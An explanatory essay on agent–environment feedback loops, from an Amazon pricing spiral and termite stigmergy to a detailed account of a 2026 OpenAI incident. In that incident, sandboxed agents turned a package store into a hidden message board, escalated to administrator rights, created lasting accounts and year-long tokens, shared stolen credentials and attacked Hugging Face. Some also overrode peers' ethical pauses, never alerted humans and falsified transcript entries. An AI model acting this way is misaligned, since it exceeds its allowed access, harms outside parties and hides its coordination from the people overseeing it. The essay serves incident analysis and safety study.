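# Feedback loops between AI agents and the environments they change

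## How one agent's action becomes another agent's input

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Most agents today run on a language model and can take actions such as writing files, posting web pages, opening accounts, changing code and making trades. Much of what they change remains after the run ends. A later agent can encounter these changes, act differently because of them, and make further changes of its own. A feedback loop forms when agents' actions change their environment and the changed environment alters later actions.

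Such loops can multiply a small error, pass a password or an instruction from one program to the next, coordinate programs that never exchange a message, or die out. The features that determine the outcome are easiest to see in very simple agents, such as the pricing programs that two booksellers used on Amazon in April 2011.

### Two sellers and a book about flies

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes two Amazon sellers that each set a price based on the other's. A researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory was looking for a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, a standard 1992 work on developmental biology that was out of print. Fifteen used copies were listed from $35.54, and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Eisen kept reloading the page until he worked out how the sellers priced the new copies. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's.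 Some hours later, bordeebook's program detected the change and set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

Suppose bordeebook's price is P. Profnath sets its price to 0.9983 × P, and bordeebook then sets its own to 1.270589 times that, or about 1.268 × P. Each daily round therefore raises the price by nearly 27 per cent, doubling it every 2.9 days. Eisen does not give bordeebook's price on the first day, but Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives it as $2,198,177.95. Applying the two factors to that price reproduces the prices Eisen recorded.

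| Rounds after the first sighting | Bordeebook's price, calculated | Bordeebook's price, recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (starting point) | $2,198,177.95 (Gawker) |
| 1 | $2,788,233 | "nearly $2.8 million" (Eisen) |
| 2 | $3,536,675 | $3,536,675.57 (Eisen) |
| 10 | $23,698,697 | $23,698,655.93 (Eisen) |

After ten rounds, the calculation is off by about $40 in $23.7 million, which rounding in the published factors can explain. A fit this close leaves little doubt that Eisen had found the whole mechanism.

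Each seller's rule makes some sense on its own. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy, relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and needed the markup to cover the cost of buying the book elsewhere. Profnath's program undercut its rival every day, but the price still rose daily because the two sellers were using what Eisen calls "factors whose products were greater than 1". With profnath's factor at 0.9983, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17 per cent would eventually have driven the price up.

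The agents in this case are the two pricing programs, although they barely qualify, since each only reads one number and writes another. The environment is everything outside an agent that it can read or change, here Amazon's listings. The state is the condition of the environment at a given moment, here the fly book's two prices. A trace is a change that an agent leaves in the environment and that another agent, or a later run of the same one, can find, as with each newly posted price.

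The number 1.268 is the loop gain, the factor by which a disturbance is multiplied each time it goes round the loop. A disturbance grows if the gain is above 1 (reinforcing feedback) and fades if it is below 1 (damping feedback). A slightly different rule for bordeebook would have made the loop damping. If it had charged $30 plus half of profnath's price, with profnath still charging 0.9983 times bordeebook's, the gain would have been about 0.5 and bordeebook's price would have settled just under $60. If someone then mistyped that price as $100 too high, the excess would fall to about $50 after one round, $25 after two and ten cents after ten. The two programs would still respond to each other every day, but their prices would barely change once the error had faded.

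The end of the episode shows why it matters whether someone corrects the prices or the rules that set them. On 19 April, the day after the peak, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and Bordeebook's program followed to $134.97, the usual 1.27059 times as much. Eisen inferred that somebody had noticed, but neither seller commented. Prices then began climbing again. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) lists the book at $237.19 on 23 April, and CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011) reports $976.98 two days later. This fourfold rise was faster than one round a day at the old factors would produce, so the sellers' rules or their timing had probably changed, but the gain was still not below 1. Even at the old pace, the price would have climbed from $134.97 back to $23.7 million in about 51 days.

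### Four steps

The same sequence underlies much more elaborate cases than this one.

1. An agent writes something into the environment.
2. The trace persists long enough for another agent to meet it.
3. Another agent, or a later run of the same agent, finds the trace.
4. That agent acts on what it found, and its action leaves a new trace.

In the fly book case, each seller's program posted a price, which stayed visible on Amazon's site. The rival's program read that price about once a day, multiplied it to set its own price, and posted the result on the site. Interrupting any of these steps would have stopped the climb. Amazon could have refused to post a seven-figure price for a book commonly found in used-book shops. Either seller could have stopped its program from reading the other's listing. Either program could also have had what Eisen calls a "sanity check", a ceiling above which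 it would not follow its rival. With a ceiling, prices would still grow by a factor of 1.268 each time both programs repriced, but only until they reached the limit.

A single agent can form a loop if it runs more than once. For example, an agent goes through all four steps by itself when it writes notes at the end of one session and reads them at the start of the next.

*Emergent Collective Memory in Decentralized Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Khushiyant, 2025) suggests that an agent needs a memory of its own to benefit from the traces other agents leave, even when it can see them. In the paper's simulation, agents moved about a grid looking for food and avoiding hazards. Some could leave markers for others, some had memory, some had both, and some had neither. Each group went through 50 runs of 100 steps and received a score that combined exploration, food and coordination. Agents with memory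 alone averaged 1,564, and agents with both memory and markers averaged 1,654. Agents with markers alone averaged 910, which was slightly below the 927 for agents with neither and well below the 1,117 for agents that moved at random.

The result comes partly from the design of this toy world. Its markers work largely by strengthening entries in the reader's memory, so they do little for a reader without a memory. The result also depends on crowding. Khushiyant reports that above roughly 0.2 agents per cell, markers outperformed individual memory by 36 to 41 per cent on combined measures, although the agents collected food less efficiently. These findings suggest only that the strength of a loop depends on the reader as well as the trace. A pricing program can do only one thing with a rival's price, but a language model that finds a half-finished script can run it, repair it, copy it, report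 it or ignore it, so no single factor such as 1.270589 describes its response.

### The state as a record of past actions

Grassi (2026), in *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems*, gives the circle a compact mathematical form. The environment changes according to the rule

S(t+1) = Ψ(S(t), x(t))

S(t) is the state of the environment at time t, including every trace still in it. The list x(t) gives what each of the N agents is doing at that time, from x₁(t) to x_N(t). Ψ (the Greek letter psi) is the rule by which the environment turns S(t) and x(t) into the next state, S(t+1). On Amazon, Ψ simply replaced an old price with a new one. In a log file, it would add a line below the existing ones.

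By itself, this formula describes any environment that agents alter, such as a quarry. Grassi completes the feedback loop with a second rule, in which the agents' next actions depend on their present ones, on the state, and on the incentives that the state creates for them, such as prices or penalties. The loop needs both rules. If the agents ignore S, the changes they make affect nobody's behaviour, and if their actions do not enter Ψ, they are only reacting to an environment they do not influence.

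An agent can be affected by earlier agents without ever meeting, recognising or knowing of them, because their past actions reach it through the present state, S(t). The state is a kind of memory, though usually a lossy one. For example, a web page listing a price of $106.23 does not show that the price was $23 million the day before.

How much the environment retains is a quantity of its own. Grassi's smallest worked example has two agents and a single number for the state:

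S(t+1) = (1 − γ) × S(t) + β × (x₁(t) − x₂(t))

Here γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the stored state that disappears at each step. The gap between the two agents' actions adds to what remains, and β (beta) sets how strongly that gap marks the environment. When γ is 0.1, a mark that nobody renews loses half its strength in six to seven steps.

Grassi chose this form because it is easy to analyse and did not fit it to data. The general results assume that the system's memory stays within bounds. Grassi considers this natural for markets and national economies, where information decays or reaches a saturation point, and it often is. But the fly book was also on a market, and nothing in the two sellers' rules made its price decay or saturate. The price rose until, most likely, a person stepped in. The assumption therefore needs checking for any particular group of software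 agents before the results are applied to it.

### Stigmergy

Biologists described this kind of coordination long before it appeared in software. In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé described how termites repair a nest and named the mechanism stigmergy, from the Greek *stigma* (goad) and *ergon* (work). By his definition, which Stigmergic Systems' *Introduction to stigmergy* reprints in French and English, the structure itself guides the termites' work: "The worker does not direct his work, but is guided by it."

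Grassé was trying to explain why insects in a colony behave as if each were alone while the colony's work looks coordinated, according to Theraulaz and Bonabeau's *A Brief History of Stigmergy*. No termite has a plan of the nest, and none gives orders. *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (2016) describes how termites at first wander more or less at random and drop mud here and there. Existing mud then attracts more mud, so a slightly larger heap draws more deposits than its neighbours and keeps growing until it becomes a pillar. This reinforcing loop is also path dependent, which means that early and possibly accidental events decide which of several outcomes it reaches. A pillar will form somewhere, but its location depends on where termites happened to drop mud first.

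Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared environment, without direct messages. Whether it produces useful order depends on how agents respond to the traces and how long the traces last. Writers on the subject tend to stress how well it works, since the trace prompts the right task at the right time with no planning or supervision. But termites evolved their responses to traces over a long time. The two Amazon programs also influenced each other only through a shared environment, and they raised the price of a textbook to 23 million dollars.

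Ant scent trails are the standard example of a trace that does not last. An ant that has found food lays a scent trail on its way back to the nest. Other ants follow the trail and add their own scent if they find food, so a good route gets stronger with use. Because the scent evaporates, the trail fades once the food is gone and returning ants stop renewing it. No ant has to discover that the trail is out of date and remove it.

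Suppose that at each step the ants add fresh scent equal to a share a of what is already on the trail, while a share γ evaporates. Under the update rule, the trail's strength is then multiplied at each step by 1 − γ + a. If 10 per cent evaporates and the ants add 8 per cent, the factor is 0.98 and the trail slowly vanishes. If they add 12 per cent, the factor is 1.02 and the trail grows. The trail therefore lasts only if the ants keep adding scent at least as fast as it evaporates.

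Most software traces don't fade on their own. A file, web page, open account or line of code stays as readable as on the day an agent created it, unless somebody deletes it or has set an expiry date. The decay rate γ is therefore zero by default, and any positive response, however weak, then puts the gain above 1. Real loops also run into other limits, such as full disks or readers who have already seen the message. In Khushiyant's simulation, markers from several agents at the same place reinforce each other, but only up to a cap of twice the normal strength, which takes effect with the fifth agent. Still, designers of software environments have to add decay deliberately, whereas ant trails fade naturally. When traces can be counted, as posts or copied files can, the counterpart of loop gain is the reproduction number, the average number of new traces that one trace causes before it disappears.

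### Information, opportunities and goals

What a later agent does with a trace depends on what the trace carries, and it helps to separate three kinds of content.

A trace carries information when it changes what the reader takes to be true. Bordeebook's program read the price its rival profnath was asking, and a coding agent can learn where to look from a note that a certain test always fails. If the information is wrong, the remedy is to correct it and find out who has already relied on it.

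A trace carries an opportunity when it changes what the agent reading it can do. The clearest example is a credential, such as a password, key or token, which gives whoever holds it access to a system. An agent that finds a working key in a shared folder can enter systems it previously could not. An installed tool or a changed permission setting has the same effect, even if the agent never learns who put it there or why. To end the opportunity, someone has to revoke the key or remove the tool, because correcting a false belief does not change what the agent can do.

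A trace carries a goal when it changes what its reader tries to achieve. Examples include a to-do list in a project folder and a message asking the next reader to finish a job and pass the request on. Carrying out a request of the second kind includes writing the next trace, so the loop can continue after the reason for the job has gone. Whether a trace can carry a goal depends heavily on the reader. The Amazon programs had fixed aims that no wording in a listing could have changed. A language model receives both its user's instructions and the contents of the files it opens as text, so it can follow a sentence as an order when the writer meant it as a description.

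One trace can carry more than one of these. If Eisen is right that bordeebook had no copy to sell, profnath's listing gave it both information (a price to calculate from) and an opportunity (a book to buy and resell). A half-built pillar comes close to giving a termite a goal, although the insect already has the urge to build. A message that agents leave for one another, such as a post on the message boards that OpenAI's agents built in a shared package store in 2026, can carry all three.

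### Chains and common causes

Many problems among agents involve no loop. If one agent misreads an invoice, a second copies the wrong amount into a ledger, and a third pays it, the error may be expensive, but it follows a one-way chain that ends at the payment. The chain becomes a loop if the payment comes back as evidence, for instance because the first agent consults past payments when it reads the next unclear invoice. More generally, a loop exists when something downstream can change what an upstream agent, or a later run of it, will read. If profnath had fixed its price by hand at $106.23 and switched off its program, bordeebook would have moved to $134.97, a markup of 27 per cent, and stayed there instead of spiralling.

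Common causes are hard to rule out because, from outside, their effects can look just like mutual influence. A thousand agents built on the same model may make the same mistake at the same time without reading each other's output. Two sellers may raise prices together because their supplier did. Common causes also need a different remedy, since deleting the traces agents leave will not help if they would have behaved alike anyway.

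Pricing software on Amazon today seems to involve both a shared cause and traces. The Sling, a publication on competition policy, argues that many sellers use repricing tools with common strategies, and that this standardisation, the shared cause, can keep prices high without direct coordination between sellers. It also argues that sellers recognise each other's strategies from the traces they leave, such as a price that changes every 15 minutes, and respond accordingly.

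Eisen could tell the difference by looking, because the prices moved in turn, hours apart, and one was always the same multiple of the other to six decimal places, which no common supplier would produce. When the pattern is less clear, the surest test is to change one agent's traces and see whether the others' traces change too. A lawsuit over Amazon's own pricing may depend partly on this kind of evidence. Washington Monthly's *How Amazon's AI Algorithms Raise the Prices You Pay* (2026) describes the allegation by the US Federal Trade Commission and several states that Amazon deliberately drew rivals' pricing algorithms into loops that pushed prices up. The commission says one Amazon program, Nessie, made more than a billion dollars in profit between 2016 and 2018. Amazon denies the allegations. According to the same account, Amazon switched the program off for a time and turned it back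 on once attention had died down. If rivals' prices rose and fell as the program was switched on and off, a shared cause such as rising costs would be a poor explanation, because costs do not depend on one company's software settings.

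## Message boards in a shared package store at OpenAI, May to July 2026

In 2026, agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found that they could leave each other any text they liked in a shared package store, whereas the two Amazon programs could leave each other only a price. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone. Within five days of one agent's request for help, about 1,200 agents had used the resulting message board, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

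Most of the evidence comes from two reports released on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* goes back to April. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* was written by two employees of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and focused almost entirely on the week from 7 to 13 July.

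### A stray file and a request

OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, which are closed-off virtual computers, and for many tasks it gives them no internet access. The agents still need to install software, so OpenAI used a product called Artifactory to host a package store, a server that keeps copies of software packages. Sandboxes that otherwise had no connection to each other all reached the same store, and agents could write to it as well as read from it.

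On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive that it could not open. It tried to reach them through the package store, failed, and accidentally left a file there. This may not have been the first such file, since OpenAI's table of events dates the first file that agents wrote to the store to 20 April.

The first message came on 12 May. An agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it could not get, and reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it. It put a note in the store that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports that the agent rated the chance of an answer as "likely no" in its chain of thought, the text a model produces while working out what to do next.

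From 13 May, other agents exploring the store began to find notes like this one and add their own, which completed the feedback loop. None of them had to break anything to take part, because OpenAI had given them all a shared login for installing packages. On 17 June, two-way messages appeared on a second Artifactory server. Over these weeks, agents also bypassed technical controls meant to keep them off the internet and out of other systems, partly by using information from the board.

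An internal OpenAI team noticed message-board activity in late May. On 27 June, staff following up a security alert traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test that were using the store as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on 4 July, the volume of agent activity took the store down. Responders investigated on 5 July, found signs of an intrusion, and took the store offline later that day. They brought up a fresh installation on 6 July.

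The new installation started empty, so the board was lost as a side effect. OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of the response did not know of the board or see why agents' messages to each other mattered. They closed the security holes they had found and let the tests resume on 7 July.

### A board made of directory names

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, which proves that the agent gained access. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

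On 8 July one of the agents discovered that it could create directories in the rebuilt store. It spent about seven hours trying to use this ability, during which it concluded that its task was impossible, because the flaw it had to use could not reveal the secret. It also noticed that other agents were using the store. At about 23:00 UTC it created a directory named zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA. The name was the message, and any agent that listed the store's directories would see it. (OpenAI dates the first write to the new board to 16:01 UTC, which probably refers to one of this agent's test directories.) The agent later went by PHASEONE10841 on the board, a name taken from its task.

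The tool that agents used to list the store sorted names in reverse alphabetical order, so names beginning with "zz" appeared first. METR suggests that the founder may have taken the prefix from a repository that happened to be called zzhacked. Later agents copied it, a small case of path dependence. About 1.2 million entries in the copy of the board that METR studied begin with "zz", most of them fragments of larger files.

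### Growth

METR reconstructed how fast other agents arrived.

| Time after the first message | Agents taking part | Messages, not counting files |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 53 | 1,188 |
| 6 hours | 76 | 1,953 |
| About 5 days (end of 13 July) | about 1,200 | about 63,000 |

Including the files that agents shared, the total passes 70,000. Growth was uneven. The second three hours brought 23 new agents and 765 messages, fewer than the first three hours did. The large increases came on 10 and 11 July, when OpenAI launched more batches of agents.

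So the board grew both because messages drew replies and newcomers and because OpenAI kept starting agents that could join. The totals combine these two effects, so they cannot give a reproduction number for the messages. The board could recruit agents but not start them, so OpenAI unknowingly limited its growth by how many agents it started.

The buildup of posts also changed how agents used the board. By the evening of 9 July, a listing of its top level was 14 megabytes long. On 10 July, an agent struggling with the clutter created a directory as its personal inbox and asked others to post replies there. Agents that later came across the idea copied it, and METR counts about 19,500 messages that used such mailboxes. When a sandbox crashed and went back to an earlier state, its agent forgot its recent work, but the agent's posts stayed up. One agent noted in its reasoning that it had evidently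 written messages it did not remember sending.

The attack on Hugging Face grew faster than the board had. Early on 11 July an agent found a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server, and another reproduced the method and posted it. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were then taking part in the attack. Over the next hours, hundreds more dropped what they were doing to join. METR found that, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined it. By the afternoon roughly 60 per cent of the board's traffic was about Hugging Face. Each success gave the agents that had not yet joined more reason to do so, until few were left outside the attack.

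The loop collapsed around 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process killed them but does not know which. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. The agents' interest may already have been weakening, because the attack had turned up little that helped them with their tasks, but the sudden stop makes it impossible to tell whether the loop would have died out by itself.

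### Why stuck agents fed the board

No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. OpenAI later found that these tasks, 22 per cent of the test, made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

An unsolved program is not necessarily impossible to solve. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw, compared with OpenAI's figure of 22 per cent. The difference may be due to models solving some of these programs another way.

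The board filled with agents that were stuck, because an agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops running. Stuck agents kept trying whatever they could reach, and the package store was one of the few things available. They had the most reason to ask for help and the most time left to help others. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up and that the more an agent reasoned, the more likely it was to end up on the board.

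A mistaken belief then kept the agents there. Within hours, they had found a shortcut to the secret strings. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would reject any string not obtained through the intended flaw. They warned newcomers about this. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have submitted the strings and finished. "The agents did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score," OpenAI writes. The warning was a trace carrying false information, and it was hard to correct because an agent stopped running once it submitted an answer and could not report what had happened.

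### Assignments, sub-assignments and a "GO"

Most posts shared information. In METR's count for 7 to 13 July, about 37,400 messages shared facts or ideas, 19,300 asked for something, 6,700 reported results and 3,800 dealt with coordination. Agents also used the board to pass on opportunities, including working passwords for outside accounts. They adopted goals from it too, which set it apart from a shared notebook.

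About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with exactly the same task as the founder and a much larger budget, and asked for the founder's notes. The founder decided that the new agent "can take over research" and posted a compressed file of findings and unfinished projects. METR calls the new agent PHASEONE[big], where the brackets mark a part of the name that OpenAI redacted. PHASEONE[big] complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and started assigning work.

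The successor sent hundreds of assignments to named agents, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Many recipients split up their assignments and passed parts on. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with the successor. Because the sample is small, the true share could be between about 17 and 48 per cent. Even at 17 per cent, one agent's choice of goals would have reached about two hundred others.

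The attack on Hugging Face began with a goal that spread the same way. On the morning of 9 July, the founder found a restricted dataset there and asked on the board whether anyone had credentials for the site. Some agents began looking for some. More than 25 hours later, one of them found working credentials and posted them for everyone. The founder did not have to direct that agent, which probably got the task from a third agent.

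Most agents did not join because of direct orders, though. METR tagged the motives expressed by 100 agents that entered the attack in its busiest hour, often several per agent. Ninety-seven hoped to learn something about how OpenAI graded their tasks, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Twenty-five were following an assignment or an agreed division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. METR had no time to check these tags closely. If they are roughly right, the board influenced most agents by changing what seemed possible and worth doing, and only a minority joined because they were told to. Some agents treated others' participation as a reason to take part. One conceded that the attack was outside its task and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

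Some agents did act on messages despite their doubts. Other agents asked the one METR calls EARLY[big] to end its run early, with a very large budget left, as an experiment that might tell them more about the grading. EARLY[big] would gain nothing from this, and it noted in its reasoning that stopping now "forfeits our chance". Other agents answered "GO ... SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW", and it agreed, reasoning that its own prospects were perhaps close to nil already. METR could not determine how the experiment turned out.

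That agent doubted whether the sacrifice was worth it, but OpenAI describes another that worried about harming others. It was preparing to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, reasoning that "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent then posted GO and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites the exchange as an example of how agents can be manipulated when they do not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

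Anyone on the board could post such a message under any name. After one agent impersonated another by mistake on 13 July, some agents began to sign their posts cryptographically, and METR found 429 signed messages. A valid signature could show that the same agent had written two messages, but not that the agent had any right to give orders. At least one reader obeyed a signed message without checking the signature.

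Posts on the board could also discourage behaviour. On 9 July an agent volunteered for a risky test on its own sandbox and never reported back. Within ten minutes other agents had posted warnings that the damage looked permanent and that nobody should repeat the test, and agents became much more careful about such experiments.

### Agents that refused or objected

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few acted on that judgment. One worked out that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity in its reasoning, and did not take part. Another had obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to do either because of the ethical risk, but it kept investigating and using other credentials that it had no right to use.

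In the clearest case of an objection changing another agent's conduct, an agent had found somebody's email login and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It suspected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), so it asked on the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it.

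The veto came from the handle 38148C, which also belongs to the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way to extract data from the company's server. The agent objected to deceiving a person, although it had already crossed several other lines. Overall, METR judged that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did.

The veto was itself a trace, and it worked because the agent that had asked was willing to wait for an answer. Another agent announced a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when none arrived. An agent that declined silently had even less effect on the others, because it removed only itself from the loop and left no message for later agents to read, while every agent that joined left messages.

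No agent told a human. METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered doing so. One dismissed the idea because reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another asked itself "We can notify? No user." and concluded that there was nobody to tell. Some raised their concerns on the board, as if the board were the responsible authority. One agent that saw a private key in a log posted a call for urgent containment there, where its readers were the agents that had probably exposed the key.

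### The slower loop through training

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a single research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI trained the research model in May and June, while the first board existed.

The training method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes whatever earned a reward more likely in future. One agent can therefore influence another through the model's parameters as well as through the package store. An agent leaves a note in a shared system, often only as a reminder to itself. A second agent finds it, infers that other agents are around, and uses the same place to exchange information. If this helps it earn a reward, training strengthens the habit, and every later agent built on the model starts out more inclined to look for other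 agents. Influence through the parameters takes weeks rather than the minutes it takes through the package store, and erasing a server does not reverse it.

OpenAI reports that it reviewed chains of thought from training and found rare cases in which agents without any official means of communication improvised one. It says that training then reinforced the behaviour. In one run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but the rate of the more serious kind, such as passing data to another agent, rose sharply.

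OpenAI trains its models to work in teams through an official collaboration tool. It believes the habit started with this training, which the models seem to have also applied in settings where the tool was switched off.

The evidence is only suggestive. OpenAI examined its own training records after the event, using automated monitors it had tuned to find this behaviour. A rise in this behaviour during training is consistent with reinforcement, but would also occur if the model were getting better at exploring its surroundings. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "likely" made the idea of using the store as a message board more evident. Settling the question would require training a similar model without any improvised channels and giving it the same test. Neither report describes such an experiment.

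### Would the agents have built a board anyway?

A common cause may explain more of this than feedback does. Thousands of copies of one model, given the same impossible tasks and access to the same package store, might come up with the same idea independently.

There is good evidence that agents invented some of these ways of communicating independently. About five hours before the founder's first message, other agents in the same test had started a board in a different part of the store, and the founder did not know about it. Agents also invented the personal inbox at least twice. The first inbox, created on the evening of 9 July, never received a message, and METR believes that the agent behind the second had not seen it. Newcomers understood cryptic posts at once, perhaps because they ran on the same or similar models. METR also notes reports of other companies' agents improvising boards.

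The wipe of 6 July was the closest thing to an experiment, because it removed every message on the old board but left the models unchanged. METR's first transcripts after the restart begin at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and agents were communicating again by 17:00 the next day, so they did not need the old messages to start a new board. But the model had trained while the first board existed, so the quick return is equally consistent with this model having learned to build a board and with any capable model building one in this position.

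Common causes are a much weaker explanation for what happened once the board existed. They do not explain the timing of the attack, or why agents abandoned the earlier board for the later one, which seems to have drawn more agents because it happened to get ahead. Agents had been running for days with the same model and kind of task before the attack, but participation jumped from about a fifth to over nine-tenths within hours of one agent posting a method.

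Agents sometimes copied each other explicitly. On 10 July, an agent inspected another's inbox, wrote in its reasoning that it would use "this new convention", and created its own inbox, which eventually held 124 entries. Handovers and sub-assignments also require another agent to have seen the message.

The agents had trouble telling whether they had influenced each other or acted alike by coincidence. As replies came in, the agent that founded the board expressed amazement that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. METR thinks this agent didn't realize that its own message had inspired them.

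The size of the board's effect is uncertain. It would help to know how many similar agents in the same test targeted Hugging Face on their own, without ever finding the board, but METR's main set of transcripts contains only agents that reached it. Those agents were also not a random sample, because stuck agents with large budgets were the most likely to find the board.

### What the investigations left out

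Calls for an explanation began before either report existed. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), published on 24 July, quotes questions including how the system had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI promised a full technical report. METR's investigation addresses the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI had a large say in what else it covered.

OpenAI set the period that METR examined, 26 June to 13 July, and the two agreed on seven questions. This scope excluded the first boards of May and most of June, the model's training, and what agents did on the board after 13 July. METR knows that a later wave of agents rediscovered the board after that date. METR saw only one transcript from before the wipe. OpenAI could also redact the text, and it removed some figures and technical details as trade secrets. METR says that none of the unexplained redactions was important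 to its conclusions.

METR had earlier described what an independent investigation after such an incident could examine. Its report lists three topics from that description that this investigation did not cover: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which held roughly 30 per cent of the activity related to the attack. The investigators could trace most messages to the agents that wrote and read them only on the third visit, when OpenAI added a much fuller set. METR estimates that the final set captures a little over 90 per cent of agents' activity on the board. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contain entries that agents had falsified, though as far as METR could tell, they did so only in small tests.

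Many transcripts run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and nobody could have read them all in six days. METR therefore left most of the reading to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators took some time to catch, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. METR worries that this made the swarm look better coordinated and better intentioned than it was, and says that it cannot rule out deliberate deception. The message counts are therefore more reliable than the classifications of motives, and single anecdotes show that something happened but not how often.

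OpenAI's report covers the longer period, but it is a company's account of its own failure. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. METR did not see the report before publication and did not set out to confirm its claims. OpenAI is the only source for the claims about the stray file, the first request for a missing file, and the reinforcement of improvised channels in training.

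## Access that outlasts the agent that gained it

OpenAI's agents left behind administrator accounts as well as messages. When staff cleaned up the company's systems on 20 July 2026, they removed 22 such accounts that agents had created. Anyone with the password to an account like this can use its administrator powers, even long after the agent that created it has stopped running.

### Why access accumulates

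A credential works for whoever holds it until it expires or somebody revokes it, which means telling the system to stop accepting it. For a group of agents that share what they find, the stock of access changes like this:

access tomorrow = access today + credentials found − credentials expired − credentials revoked

Ending an agent's run does not by itself remove the access it gained. Many credentials last for months or years, and someone usually has to know that a credential has leaked before it is revoked, so by default the number of leaked credentials that still work grows.

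Access can also lead to more access, because systems hold credentials for other systems. Much software logs in through service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people. Since no person is there to type the password, it is often stored in a file or setting, where an agent that takes over the machine may find it. Service accounts also tend to have more permissions than they need, because a missing permission stops a program at once, while an extra one causes no visible trouble. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) quotes a talk in which OpenAI staff named these extra permissions among the weaknesses that let agents spread through the company's own infrastructure.

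A credential shared by several people or programs is easy to set up, but the logs show the same name for every user, and revoking it locks all of them out.

### From a shared login to administrator accounts

On 26 June, an agent used the shared credential for OpenAI's package store and a previously unknown flaw in the store's software to obtain administrator rights. Another agent then used those rights to create a lasting account. OpenAI mentions one such account in its narrative but lists two in its table of events, created 13 and 22 minutes after the first agent obtained the rights.

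For the next eight days, agents used this access to run their own programs on the store. On 5 July, responders took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They also removed the shared credential from new runs on 5 and 6 July. By 6 July OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*.

The agents soon began collecting access again. On 9 July, they got the rebuilt store to issue tokens that required no login and stayed valid for a year, far longer than any of these agents would run. They tried to use these tokens to gain administrator rights but failed for at least the next few days.

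That evening they also found a working credential in a public archive of leaked text. It gave them access to a customer's account at a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. Within 45 minutes, agents were uploading files to the account, which they came to use to store stolen credentials and attack programs outside OpenAI.

### Fourteen credentials on the board

On the morning of 10 July, an agent found 14 credentials belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset. It checked that the accounts had write access and posted all 14 credentials on the board. Until then, only that agent could have used what it had found. If all of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board by 13 July had seen the post, each of them could have opened all 14 accounts. The actual number of agents that could do so was lower, because some stopped before others started.

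OpenAI's account of the next two days describes agents sharing credentials across evaluations that were meant to be separate. Early on 11 July, agents posted credentials taken from Hugging Face's production systems, the machines that run its public service. An agent in another evaluation used one of them to obtain working credentials for Hugging Face's cloud storage, then reported on the board what the new credentials gave access to. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential from the board to read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset.

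Some agents benefited without breaking into anything themselves. On the evening of 11 July, one evaluation read files of stolen data that agents elsewhere had already placed in a public dataset. The next day, several evaluations copied secrets from Hugging Face to public locations, and others downloaded and decrypted them. A reviewer who looked only at the agents that downloaded the secrets would have seen them fetch public files.

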